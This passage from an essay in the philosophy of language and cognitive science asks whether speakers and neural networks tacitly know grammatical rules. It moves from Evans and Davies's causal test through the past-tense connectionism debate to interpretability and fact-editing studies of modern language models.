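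Alexander Miller has defended Evans and Davies against this objection. As Thornton reports his reply, it doesn't matter what a theory's axioms talk about, because any theory whose constraints ensure that it yields the meanings of sentences is a theory of meaning. The expanded list also fails the mirror constraint. Its hypotheses about causes play no part in deriving the meaning of "Fa", which follows from that sentence's own axiom, so the derivations still have nothing in common. To satisfy the constraint, the theory needs an axiom for "a" that contributes to ten derivations, each ending in a statement about John. Such an axiom is hard to distinguish from one that says "a" stands for John.

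This answers Wright only if we already accept the mirror constraint, and he could fairly ask why the derivations should match the causes when we could list the causes separately. The best reason is probably that, with separate lists of meanings and causes, we would know that all ten sentences with "a" are about John and that they have a common cause, but not how these two facts are related.

Wright also noticed that Evans's account provides for only twenty states, although the theory he was discussing has 21 axioms. If a speaker has Evans's dispositions for the ten names and the ten predicates, she already understands every sentence, so there is nothing left for the axiom about joining names to predicates to describe. Yet without this axiom, the theory can't be used to work out the meaning of any sentence. Wright concludes that Evans hasn't given a satisfactory account of what the axioms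 describe in speakers. This is a good objection to Evans's original definition, but it has less force against Davies, because in his version the axiom about joining corresponds to a further common factor that a speaker may or may not have.

Wright also objects that Evans's definitions are circular. Evans defines tacit knowledge of a name by what a speaker would do if she had tacit knowledge of predicates, and tacit knowledge of a predicate by what she would do if she had tacit knowledge of names. Wright accepts that our understanding of words does seem to be interdependent in this way, and that a circular account can still be informative. But he thinks the definition of a disposition should say what it is a disposition to do, and when.

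One way out is to define all twenty dispositions at once. There are ten states of one kind and ten of another, and whenever a speaker has one of each and hears the corresponding sentence, the two states together cause her to judge that it is true in certain circumstances. Her state for "a" is then the one that contributes to all her judgments about John, and we can define it without first explaining what it is to understand "F". Similarly, we can't explain what a lock or a key does without mentioning the other, but we can easily explain both by describing how they work together.

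Finally, Wright argued that Evans's account doesn't fit what philosophers of language do. If the axioms describe states that we can detect only from learning and loss, nobody should decide which words are names and which are predicates before collecting data on learning and loss. But philosophers took most of their categories from the logician Gottlob Frege, and relied on their own intuitions about what sentences mean. Wright conceded that this may show only that they hadn't absorbed the right account of their project. The objection seems more a criticism of them than of Evans.

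### Pigeons

Wright proposed an alternative based on homing pigeons, which can find their way home from places they have never been. To explain how, we could try to write a program that takes in whatever a pigeon can sense and works out which way the pigeon should fly. We would then have to find out whether pigeons are built to carry out this program. Nobody would conclude that a pigeon knows the theory the program is based on. Wright writes that the purpose of the exercise is to make pigeons "intelligible as a sophisticated sort of mechanism".

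A theory of meaning would play the role of the program for speakers. We could devise one from the armchair, but we would need science to find out whether speakers embody it. Wright thinks this comparison also explains why the theory should have finitely many axioms, because we have no idea how to build a computer that contains infinitely many independent pieces of information. He sees no reason why each axiom should correspond to just one neural state. He admits that we still need an explanation of what it is for a system to "embody" information.

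Miller replies that Wright's proposal presupposes the mirror constraint, and this seems right. Many programs will match in the direction they send a pigeon from each starting point, just as there are at least three theories of Evans's language. If there is a fact about which program the pigeon embodies, something about the causes of its behaviour must determine it. Wright can drop the requirement of one state for each axiom, but he must replace it with something, or a speaker who has memorised a list will count as embodying the 21-axiom theory.

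### Peacocke's level 1.5

Christopher Peacocke suggested a different answer in *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986). He started from the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for explaining a system that processes information. At level 1, we say what the system computes and why. At level 2, we give the algorithm it uses, and at level 3 we explain how the brain or machine carries out that algorithm. Peacocke added level 1.5, at which we say what information the algorithm draws on.

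In Evans's language, all competent speakers are the same at level 1, because they assign the same meanings to the same sentences. Suppose one speaker works out what the name stands for before interpreting the predicate, and another does the reverse. They use different algorithms, so they differ at level 2. But both draw on the information that "a" stands for John and that "F" applies to bald people, so they are alike at level 1.5. Someone who has memorised the list instead draws on the information that "Fa" means that John is bald.

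This fits Chomsky's view that a grammar describes what speakers know, not the steps they go through when they speak. The derivational theory of complexity is a claim about level 2, so a grammar could fail psychologists' tests of that theory and still be right about level 1.5.

At Peacocke's level, the speaker whose memory cells share their nutrients does not draw on the information that "a" stands for John. The only information she uses when she hears a sentence is the entry for that sentence, and the nutrients aren't information. This is the right result, but it depends on what "draw on" means, and that phrase needs explaining as much as Wright's "embody" does. One natural explanation is that a speaker draws on information when a state with that content causes her to understand the sentence as she does, and does so because of its content. This explanation relies on causes, so it brings us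 back to Davies's question about which cases have a cause in common.

Peacocke's and Davies's accounts can still disagree. A speaker's brain might contain ten separate copies of the information that "a" stands for John, one for use with each predicate, so that she uses the first copy for "Fa" and the second for "Ga". On Peacocke's account, she seems to draw on this information every time, so the axiom describes her correctly at level 1.5. On Davies's account, her understanding of the ten sentences has no causal common factor. Damaging or correcting one copy would affect her understanding of only one sentence, as if she had memorised the list.

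If we only want to know what information she uses to understand a sentence, Peacocke's verdict seems fine. But we say that she tacitly knows what "a" stands for partly to explain why she gets all ten sentences right, and for this speaker the axiom doesn't explain that. The ten copies might agree because she learned them all from the same teacher, and they could later stop agreeing.

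## The past-tense debate over rules in neural networks

Evans's speakers are imaginary, so nobody can count their internal states. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), by the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, describes a real system that raises the same question. They trained a small neural network to give the past tense of English verbs, and they could inspect every weight in it.

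Rumelhart and McClelland argued against the view that a speaker's brain stores grammatical rules as statements, in a code that only her language system can read. They thought that a mechanism could behave as a rule describes without any part of it stating the rule, and they illustrated this with an example from Elizabeth Bates. In a honeycomb, balls of wax press against one another and settle into a regular pattern. We can describe the pattern with a rule, but the wax contains no statement of it.

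The past tense was a difficult test for this idea, because it had seemed to show children acquiring a rule. Most English verbs add "-ed", which is pronounced differently in "walked", "jogged" and "patted" depending on the verb's last sound. Others, such as "go" and "sing", are irregular. Young children use only a few past forms, mostly of common irregular verbs, and usually get them right. Later they start saying "comed" or "camed" instead of "came", which linguists call overregularisation. The correct forms return over several years. In 1958 Jean Berko reported that children could also form the past tense of invented verbs, often saying "ricked" after learning "rick". Children are unlikely to have heard "ricked" or "comed" from adults, so Berko concluded that they had unconsciously learned a rule.

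### How the network worked

The network had 460 input units, which coded the sounds of a verb, and 460 output units, which coded the sounds of its past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, for a total of 211,600 connections, with no layers in between.

A set of active units has no order, so Rumelhart and McClelland needed a way to represent the order of sounds in a word. They split each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. If # marks the edge of a word, "cat" becomes #ka, kat and at#. A unit for every possible group would have required about two billion connections, and the network could not have applied what it learned about one sound to similar sounds. Each unit therefore responded to a sequence of three features instead. One unit was activated by any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, as in "came". Each group of three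 sounds activated sixteen of these units, along with many units for similar sequences, which helped the network to generalise.

Each output unit added up the weights of its connections from the active input units. If this total is *net* and the unit's threshold is *θ*, the probability that the unit came on was

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*net* − *θ*)/*T*))

where *T* is a constant that sets how random the units are. A unit whose total equals its threshold comes on half the time, and one whose total exceeds it by 3*T* comes on about 95% of the time.

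All the weights started at zero. After each verb, the training procedure compared every output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the procedure added 1 to the weight of each connection to it from an active input unit and lowered its threshold by 1. If a unit was on when it should have been off, the procedure subtracted 1 from those weights and raised the threshold by 1. It changed nothing for units that were right.

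Rumelhart and McClelland used a network with only eight input and eight output units to show why this produces overregularisation. Each input switched on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to repeat the first two and swap 7 with 8, so that 247 became 248. Of the 18 possible inputs, they made one an exception, 147, which stayed as 147. They first trained the network 20 times on the exception and one regular case, and it learned both fairly well. Then they trained it on all 18. After 10 rounds the network was treating 147 as regular, and after 40 it still got 147 wrong more than half the time. After 500 it was almost always right on all 18 inputs.

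The training procedure stayed the same throughout. At first, 17 of every 18 examples pushed the weights towards swapping 7 and 8, outweighing the exception. Once the network made few mistakes on the regular examples, they changed the weights little, and the exception could gradually shift them.

### Training on verbs

The real simulation used 506 verbs in three groups.

| Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Use |
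|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 2 | 8 | Trained alone for 10 rounds |
| 410 of medium frequency | 334 | 76 | Added to the first 10 for another 190 rounds |
| 86 of lower frequency | 72 | 14 | Kept for testing, without training |

In the first ten rounds the network did about equally well on regular and irregular verbs. When the 410 new verbs were added, its performance on the common irregular verbs dropped, and from about round 11 to round 30 it favoured forms like "comed" and "camed" over "came". It then recovered slowly, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs it had trained on.

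The output units rarely spelled a word exactly, so Rumelhart and McClelland used another network to score possible words by how many of the active units each one accounted for. They counted any word that scored at least 0.2 as a response. For 60 of the 72 unfamiliar regular verbs, the correct past tense was among the responses, and for 48 of those it was the only response. The network also learned some irregular patterns, giving "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", though it gave "weeped" and "clinged" too. Some other responses were strange, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". For six verbs, including "jump" and "pump", no word reached 0.2.

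Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that they could account for children's learning while treating rules only as descriptions of the language. Their network used the same weights to produce every form, whether regular or irregular, familiar or new. They added that in one sense the whole network could count as a single large rule for forming past tenses, though they didn't think this description was quite right either.

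The network does show that producing "ricked" and "comed" doesn't prove that a system stores a statement of the rule. But under Devitt's distinction, a system may embody a rule without stating it, so the lack of a statement in the weights leaves open whether the network embodied the rule for regular verbs. Davies later argued that distributed coding prevents networks from having the common causes that his test requires.

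### Pinker and Prince's reply

Pinker and Prince published a long, detailed reply, *On Language and Connectionism*, in 1988. They admired the network for being explicit enough to make testable predictions, but argued that it failed as a theory of how people form past tenses.

They began with the coding. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". Both words consist of the same groups of three sounds, so the network couldn't tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" sound alike but have no such groups in common. The coding also made unnatural patterns too easy to learn. The network could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy it, yet no known language forms words by reversing them.

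Because the network received only sounds, it also had to treat words that sound the same as one word. The past tense of "ring" is "rang" and that of "wring" is "wrung", but the network received the same input for both verbs. Baseball fans say that a batter "flied out", not "flew out", even though "fly" is normally irregular. According to Pinker and Prince, this is because speakers derive the baseball verb from the noun "fly", meaning a ball hit high in the air, and verbs made from nouns are regular. To get such cases right, a learner has to know which word is involved and how it is built.

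Pinker and Prince also objected that the network learned about the past tense in isolation. The "-ed" ending is pronounced as *t* after sounds like *p* and *k*, and the endings of plurals like "cats", possessives, and verbs like "hits" are pronounced as *s* after the same sounds. They attribute this pattern to one rule that applies to all these endings, whereas separate networks for the past tense and the plural would each have to learn it. Their claim that a single mechanism helps to explain both "walked" and "cats" is much like the claims about common causes that Davies's test is meant to assess.

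Pinker and Prince say that Rumelhart and McClelland's network failed on 24 of the 72 new regular verbs, or 33%, but for 12 of those it also produced the correct form. Excluding them leaves 12 failures, or 17%, which is still far worse than an adult, who would have no trouble with "jump". Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that the young children in Berko's study gave the regular form for invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate what children know, and that in any case children grow into adults who don't make these mistakes.

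The evidence about children was more damaging. The network started to overregularise when Rumelhart and McClelland raised the proportion of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. Pinker and Prince found in records of four children's speech that about half of their verbs were regular throughout, including when the children began to overregularise. So a sudden influx of regular verbs can't be what causes children to say "comed". Pinker and Prince suggested that children may first have to work out that a form such as "came" is the past tense of "come".

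They also explained errors like "ated" differently. The network could produce them by blending "ate" with "eated", but children also say "wenting" and "wents", which suggests that children sometimes mistake an irregular past form for the basic form of the verb. When the psychologist Stan Kuczaj gave children the basic form and asked for the past tense, errors like "ated" almost disappeared.

Finally, Pinker and Prince sketched a simple program that learns rules and overregularises too. It compares verbs with their past tenses, records each change as a possible rule, and strengthens a rule whenever another verb fits it. For instance, "speak" and "spoke" might give it a rule that changes the vowel between *p* and *k*. To choose a past tense, it multiplies each rule's strength by how well the verb matches that rule, and applies the rule with the highest score. Suppose "speak" has a match of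 0.75 with the irregular rule and 0.2 with the regular one. If their strengths are 1 and 2, they score 0.75 and 0.4, and the program produces "spoke". Once more regular verbs have raised the regular rule's strength to 4, that rule scores 0.8 and the program produces "speaked".

If both kinds of system can overregularise, children's errors neither show that Rumelhart and McClelland were right nor support Berko's inference that children have a rule.

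### One network and all networks

Most of these faults are specific to the 1986 network. Its designers could have coded words differently, changed the mix of verbs, or added layers between input and output. They could also have added units for meaning, which would distinguish "ring" from "wring". Pinker and Prince thought this last change would give the network too much information, because a verb's past tense depends on which word it is and hardly ever on its meaning. The evidence on this point is disputed. McClelland and Patterson reported in a 2002 review of the debate that regular past tenses are sensitive to both the sound and the meaning of the verb, as one would expect from a network but not from a uniform rule.

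Pinker and Prince's wider claim was that many of the failures came from central features of networks, and that designers could fix them only by copying theories with rules. To assess this, they distinguished three things a defender of networks might be saying:

- Networks are the hardware on which the brain runs rules, much as a computer's circuits run a program.
- Networks replace rules, which are at best rough summaries of what the networks do.
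- Networks do process something like symbols, but studying them will change our ideas of which symbols and which operations there are.

Rumelhart and McClelland presented their work as support for replacing rules. Pinker and Prince thought the network was closer to the last option, because it contained an unusual but recognisable theory of how words are built. For example, it produced past tenses directly from the sounds of verbs, with no separate representation of a stem or an ending. They admitted that it was hard to say exactly why the network produced no answer for "jump", and suspected that it had generalised too little from its training verbs. But they thought the failure also revealed a deeper fault, that the network had no representation of a stem as such. The regular rule applies to any stem, but the network had only learned what to do with particular combinations of sounds.

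### Systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn offered an argument against networks that doesn't depend on any particular one. They defended what they called the classical view, on which thinking consists of operations on symbols built out of parts, as sentences are built out of words.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that our abilities to think particular thoughts come in groups, which they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The classical view easily explains this, since both thoughts consist of the same three symbols, and whoever can assemble one has what she needs to assemble the other. But a network might have one unit that stands for John loving Mary and another for Mary loving John. They concluded that networks leave systematicity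 unexplained, because nothing in the general idea of a network requires a system with one of these units to have the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a designer could build a network that understands both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". They wanted an explanation of why we never find people who understand only one of them, a pattern they called systematicity. But critics, including the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, have pointed out that the classical view doesn't guarantee systematicity either. A classical machine could have a rule that allows "John" before "loves" but allows "Mary" only after it. To predict systematicity, the classical view needs the extra assumption that the rules are general, and a defender of networks might reasonably ask to make a similar assumption about how networks learn.

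Systematicity in this sense is also different from Davies's causal systematicity. Someone who memorised all eight sentences of our toy language would understand both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", so her abilities would be systematic. But those abilities would have no common cause, so she would fail Davies's test.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that the brain is a network. A classical system can run on a network, just as it can on a computer, and they thought the usual arguments for networks made sense only as claims about how the brain carries out classical processes. Paul Smolensky replied that networks could represent structure in their own way.

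### Rules that nobody has written down

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it was a mistake to describe this debate, as people often do, as one between those who believe the mind contains explicit rules and those who don't. A classical machine must have explicit symbols for the things it operates on, but the rules it operates by may be explicit or implicit. In Devitt's terms, a rule-explicit machine represents its rules, while a rule-implicit one only embodies them.

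A machine with no stored instructions could be wired to copy whatever verb is in one part of its memory into another part and then add "-ed". It would be classical, because it operates on a symbol for the verb and a symbol for the ending, but it would contain no statement of the past-tense rule. Even a machine that reads its instructions must have some implicit rules, because otherwise it would need another rule for reading each rule, and so on forever.

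Showing that speakers have no stored statement of a rule doesn't refute the classical view. Rumelhart and McClelland's honeycomb example is a good reply to someone who thinks the rule must be written down in the brain, but Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept the example.

### Rules as operations on variables

The psychologist Gary Marcus gave a clearer account of what a network would need in order to have a rule, most fully in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He defines a rule as an operation on a variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything of a certain kind. In the regular past-tense rule, "stem + ed", the variable "stem" can be any verb stem. McClelland and Patterson, who reject this account of the past tense, describe such a rule in the same way, as one that applies regardless of the verb's sound, meaning or frequency.

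This suggests testing a system on items with features that never came up in training. That is more demanding than giving it a new verb, which may resemble verbs it already knows. For instance, Pinker and Prince say that English speakers who pronounced "Bach" in the German way would add a *t* to form the past tense of a hypothetical verb "to Bach", though no English word contains the final sound of "Bach".

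Marcus used a simpler test, copying binary numbers. Suppose a network with four input units and four output units has to copy strings of four digits, and trains only on strings ending in 0, such as 0110 and 1010. Most people seeing these examples would expect 1111 to stay as 1111. But with Rumelhart and McClelland's training procedure, the weight from the last input unit to the last output unit would remain at zero, because that input unit is never active during training. If the last output unit came on by mistake, the procedure would raise its threshold and lower its other weights. Given 1111, the network would therefore probably answer 1110.

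This isn't exactly a mistake, because all the examples also fit the rule "copy the first three digits and end with 0". Still, people seem to prefer the simpler rule, and Marcus thinks this is because they represent it with a variable. A different network might do the same if it used one set of weights to copy each digit in turn, because what it learned from the first three positions would also apply to the last. Marcus accepted that some networks can represent variables, but thought that these networks would be implementing rules. So his test doesn't separate networks from classical machines.

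### Modern networks

In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the past tense with a type of network that linguists had begun to use for other tasks. It reads a verb one sound at a time and then produces the past tense the same way, using the same weights at every step, so it doesn't need to represent verbs as groups of three sounds. It learned almost all of its training verbs, both regular and irregular, and did very well on regular verbs that it hadn't seen. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms no longer applied. At least one still applies, because any network that receives only sounds must treat "ring" and "wring" alike.

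Kirov and Cotterell also reported that the network's past tenses for invented verbs resembled people's. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater tested this claim by training the network many times from different random starting weights, and found that the match with people varied considerably between runs. Even when they treated each run as one participant and combined the results, the network matched people less well than an older rule-learning program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes. In 2022 Xiaomeng Ma and Lingyu Gao found that transformers also did well on new regular verbs, but that their past tenses for invented verbs matched people's only weakly.

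Albright and Hayes's program learns many rules of varying strength, and how readily it adds "-ed" depends on the sound of the verb. People's judgments of regular past tenses also depend on sound. The program is more like the one Pinker and Prince sketched than like the single uniform rule they defended, so its success isn't a simple victory for rules. McClelland and Patterson count sensitivity to sound as evidence against rules, but their objection applies only to a theory with one uniform rule.

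Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was not clear who had won, though the main ideas behind the 1986 network had spread through the study of language and encouraged researchers to take statistical patterns in language more seriously. Their verdict seems fair on the past tense itself. The early network was a poor model of adult speakers, and later networks have avoided many of its faults, but we cannot tell from either fact whether a network that forms regular past tenses correctly does so with a single mechanism.

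Both sides mostly compared outputs, which can't settle this question. Pinker and Prince came closest to answering it when they considered what produced the 1986 network's "-ed". Much of the activation for the ending came from features that many verbs share, such as their final sounds, but some came from features of the particular verb. The regular past tenses therefore shared some of their causes, and it isn't obvious whether that is enough for Davies's test.

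## Whether distributed networks can meet the causal test

The regular past tenses that the 1986 network produced had some causes in common. Davies argued in papers from 1989 and 1990 that a network with distributed representations cannot do much better, because of how it codes its inputs.

### Davies's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A system tacitly knows a rule only if it is causally systematic for the pattern that the rule describes, so that one mechanism is at work in every case.
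2. One mechanism can be at work in every case only if the inputs share a physical property that engages it.
3. In a network with distributed representations, the inputs that fall under a rule share no such property.
4. Strictly speaking, then, the network doesn't tacitly know the rule. To say that it does is at best approximately true.

Davies calls this shared property syntactic, in a sense unrelated to grammar. In the ten sentences about John in Evans's language, the property is the letter "a". If people instead wrote John's name with a different mark before each predicate, a speaker would have to learn ten marks. Her understanding of the ten sentences would have no common cause unless something in her first converted the marks into a single signal.

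This exception matters because the shared property doesn't have to be present in the system's input. A child and a man who say "dog" make quite different sounds, and a hearer presumably converts both into a common form before working out what they mean. The shared property could appear at a later stage, and one mechanism could take over from there.

Davies's reason for thinking that networks lack the property comes from Paul Smolensky's example of coffee, which Budding explains with the phrases "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". A symbolic system would use the same symbol for coffee in both. In a distributed network, the pattern of activation for coffee varies with the rest of the phrase. These patterns may resemble one another, but no single pattern is present whenever the input mentions coffee.

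This doesn't follow from distributed representation alone, because a network could code each word as a pattern over many units and use the same pattern every time. Transformers start this way. Their first stage, the embedding layer, gives "coffee" the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, so at this stage a transformer has the property that Davies wants, at least for single words. Grammar needs more than this. The agreement rule covers both "keys" and "dogs" because they are plural, but the two words have different lists of numbers, so the question is whether plural subjects have something in common inside the network.

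### Rules as approximations

*On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) does not treat it as a defect that rules describe networks only approximately. It distinguishes conscious rule-following from intuitive skills such as speaking fluently. In a symbolic game-playing program, some parts propose moves and others evaluate them, so the parts deal with the same things as the whole program. The units of a network deal with finer features. We describe the past-tense network as turning "go" into "went", but its units respond to things like a rounded sound between two others. Smolensky calls this change of subject matter a dimension shift and compares it to explaining heat by the motion of molecules.

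On Smolensky's view, a complete and exact account of an intuitive skill has to include units and weights. Rules stated in terms of verbs and subjects describe the behaviour well enough for many purposes, but they only approximate the exact laws, roughly as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. When someone consciously applies a textbook rule, however, he thinks the rule describes her processing with reasonable precision.

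He accepts that a network can follow exact rules by running a symbolic program, but he claims that the networks that best model intuition do not work this way. In 1988 he called this claim a hunch and thought a substantial test of it was probably at least a decade away.

The comparison with physics helps Davies's opponents only if the approximation concerns causes. The nearest-noun rule gives the right verb in most sentences, so it approximates the behaviour of a system that follows the subject rule. If approximating the outputs were enough, we could credit that system with approximate knowledge of both rules. To meet the causal test approximately, a network must handle nearly all the cases by nearly the same mechanism. How close a particular network comes to this is a matter of degree, and Davies's argument doesn't settle it.

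Applying the test strictly also has an odd result. A network that handles new sentences using largely shared weights would fail, as would a speaker who has memorised a list of sentences. Both lack a perfect common cause, but only the speaker has to learn each sentence separately. This is a reason to consider how far a network falls short, not just whether it does.

### Networks without separate beliefs

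Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) draw a more radical conclusion about the same kind of network in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. This is the same Stich who distinguished stored rules from beliefs. They say we ordinarily treat beliefs and desires as separate states, each of which can cause something on one occasion and do nothing on another. Suppose Alice goes to her office, where she wants to send some e-mail and also to see her research assistant. Either desire would have been enough to take her there, but we assume there is a fact about whether one of them or both did.

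Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether each of 16 propositions was true, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have fleas". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights if each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two propositions that were not in the training set, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

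They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no single part of B stored the extra proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no common feature of such networks that can be described in terms of units and weights. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether this piece of information played a part in a particular judgment. If human memory works the same way, they argue, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston does not. They take no position on whether human memory does work this way.

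Ramsey, Stich and Garon's conclusion about beliefs doesn't apply to tacit knowledge of grammar, since stored rules aren't beliefs. But Evans and Davies also require separate states for tacit knowledge, such as a speaker's state for the name "a". If language models store grammar the way Network A stores facts about animals, they have no such states for grammatical rules.

The differences between Networks A and B don't show that one extra proposition changes all the weights, because two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they train on exactly the same propositions. Propositions might also be stored separately even though many weights contribute to every judgment. Ramsey and colleagues discuss a word processor, which may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone who understood the system could still erase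 that sentence without changing the others. They admit that a network might also have a hidden system of separate codes, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but say their critics must show that such a system is likely.

They also consider the suggestion that a network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation that the sentence produces. They reply that activations are too brief to be beliefs. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although the belief is rarely active. Knowledge of grammar also lasts when it isn't in use, so a pattern of activation can at most be the signal to which a model's weights respond.

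Network A's input code for "dogs" is 11000011 in every proposition about dogs, so these inputs share a physical property. If Ramsey and colleagues are right that the network has no separate states, this bears directly on Davies's argument, because it means a shared property in the inputs isn't enough to give a system a common mechanism.

### Budding's weaker condition

Budding accepts Davies's requirement of causal systematicity but thinks his condition on the inputs is too strict. One of her examples is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies would require all inputs about the Eiffel Tower to share some unit or pattern of activation, whereas Budding requires only that inputs with similar meanings lie close together.

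Closeness here means distance between lists of numbers. A list of three numbers marks a point in ordinary space, and we can calculate the distance between a language model's much longer lists in the same way. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get nearby lists. Budding argues that this closeness plays the role of Davies's shared property, because it leads the model to process similar inputs in similar ways. She grants that it is hard to confirm that the processing is the same.

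Closeness may do this job for tourist attractions, but for agreement it can group the wrong words together. In the following example, I have made up activations for four nouns on three units:

| Noun | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| dogs | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| key | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The distance between "keys" and "key" is about 3.7, and between "keys" and "dogs" about 4.9. "Dogs" is also nearer to "dog" than to "keys". A network that treated nearby nouns alike would tend to give "keys" the verb that suits "key". We should expect something similar in real models, because a noun's singular and plural occur in similar contexts.

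Even when a system represents plural subjects close together, its correct verbs may not have a common cause. A program could store a thousand sentence openings, each with its correct verb, and complete a new opening by copying the verb from the nearest stored one. If plural subjects are close to one another, the program will often be right about new sentences. Yet "the dogs" may get its verb from one entry and "the wolves" from another, so deleting the first entry would not affect the verb for "the wolves". All the answers depend on the procedure for finding the nearest entry, but that procedure works the same way for singular and plural subjects, and for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't explain agreement in particular.

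### Editing facts

Budding doesn't rely on closeness alone. Her main evidence that similar inputs share a mechanism is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of how language models store facts. They first looked for the activations that mattered most to a model's answer, by corrupting its activations until it no longer gave the right answer and then restoring the original values bit by bit until it did. The important activations were in the middle layers, in the part of each layer that is an ordinary network of units. Meng and colleagues suggested that this part works like a store of keys and values. The pattern for "Space Needle", for example, would be a key that retrieves information about the Space Needle, such as its location.

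They then changed the weights in one middle layer so that the pattern at the word "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" would retrieve a new location. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model's description of a walk to it also included passing the Brandenburg Gate. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases of the original sentence and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding argues that we should expect this if each fact has a causal common factor. If the model had memorised every sentence separately, changing one would not have changed its paraphrases.

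This is reasonable evidence that the paraphrases have something in common inside the model, but it doesn't show that their original answers had a common cause. Suppose a speaker has memorised ten separate sentences that put the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and someone then tells her to say "Berlin" whenever she hears the tower's name. All ten answers will change, although she still remembers the ten sentences. The edit might likewise add something that overrides whatever the model did before. It would be better evidence if removing a state made all the paraphrases fail together.

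A later result makes this worry more serious. Budding reports that Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other places in the network worked about as well as editing the places that Meng and colleagues had identified. If information passes through several places, an edit at any of them can change the output, so a successful edit doesn't show where the original information was stored. Budding accepts that the method may not reliably find common factors. She adds that a fact may be spread over several layers, and that an edit may affect unrelated facts because the same units serve many purposes. She calls the evidence preliminary.

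This evidence also concerns facts, and grammar is a harder case. Most sentences about the Eiffel Tower's location contain its name, so a mechanism that responds to the name can cover them. But no single word occurs in every sentence to which the agreement rule applies. A mechanism for this rule has to work for any noun, including new ones, and identify which noun is the subject. Budding thinks there is fairly robust evidence that language models learn grammatical rules, but she doesn't test any of those rules against Davies's conditions.

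### A direction as the shared property

The last column of the table provides a better reply to Davies. No single unit separates the plural nouns from the singular ones. Unit 1 is higher for "dog" than for "dogs", but lower for "key" than for "keys". Yet if we add the first two activations and subtract the third, we get 2 for both plurals and −2 for both singulars. This combination picks out a direction in the space of activations, and a noun's score measures how far its activation pattern lies in that direction. Patterns that vary greatly between contexts can still have exactly the same score.

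Units respond to scores of this kind, which answers the objection that we can always invent some combination of numbers that four nouns have in common. A unit that receives input from these three units with weights of 1, 1 and −1 would get a total of 2 from both "keys" and "dogs", and the differences between the two patterns would not affect it. For that unit, the score is a physical property that determines what the input causes, which is how Davies defines a syntactic property. In ordinary computers, too, two copies of the same symbol needn't be physically identical, because the circuits treat any voltage in a certain range as a 1.

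To say what a real network would need, let **h** be the list of activations at one place in the network, and **v** the list of numbers that picks out the direction. The score is

*s* = **v** · **h** = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *vₙhₙ*

For *s* to be the property that plural subjects share, and for agreement to have a common cause, four things would have to be true:

- The same **v** works in every context. Plural subjects have scores in one range and singular subjects have scores in another, whether the noun is common or rare and whether or not there is an attractor. If we need a new **v** for each type of sentence, we have found several properties instead of one.
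- The network uses the score to choose the verb. Changing *s* and nothing else switches the verb, and changing other aspects of **h** doesn't. To make "keys" singular in the table, we would subtract 4/3 from units 1 and 2 and add 4/3 to unit 3, which changes the score from 2 to −2.
- The same later mechanism responds to the score in every case. Otherwise one mechanism might read it after "dogs" and another after "keys", and the two would share a signal but not a cause.
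- The network finds the subject in a general way. It may learn noun by noun which words are plural, as speakers must with "children" and "sheep", but it can't have a separate way of finding the subject for each sentence.

A network that met these conditions would be causally systematic for agreement even if its code for every noun varied with the context. A rule would also describe it more exactly than Smolensky expected. Davies's argument doesn't rule this out, because the whole patterns can differ and still have a property in common. But his conclusion would stand if the direction varied with the context, or if different mechanisms read it in different sentences. We can find out which is the case only by experimenting on trained models.

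### Representing and correlating

Suppose a model does have such a direction. We still need a reason to say that a high score represents the subject as plural, and not just that the score goes up when the subject is plural. Budding leaves open what gives a state its meaning, and refers readers to the philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan. Like Davies, Budding requires only the inputs and outputs to have meanings, not the states in between.

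Correlation with plural subjects is weak evidence that a state tracks them, because in ordinary text plural subjects usually occur with plural nearest nouns, verbs like "are", and talk of more than one thing. We can separate these by choosing sentences in which they differ. "The key to the cabinets" has a singular subject but a plural nearest noun. "The scissors are" has a plural subject but may be about one object, so a high score here would suggest that the state tracks grammatical number, not how many things there are.

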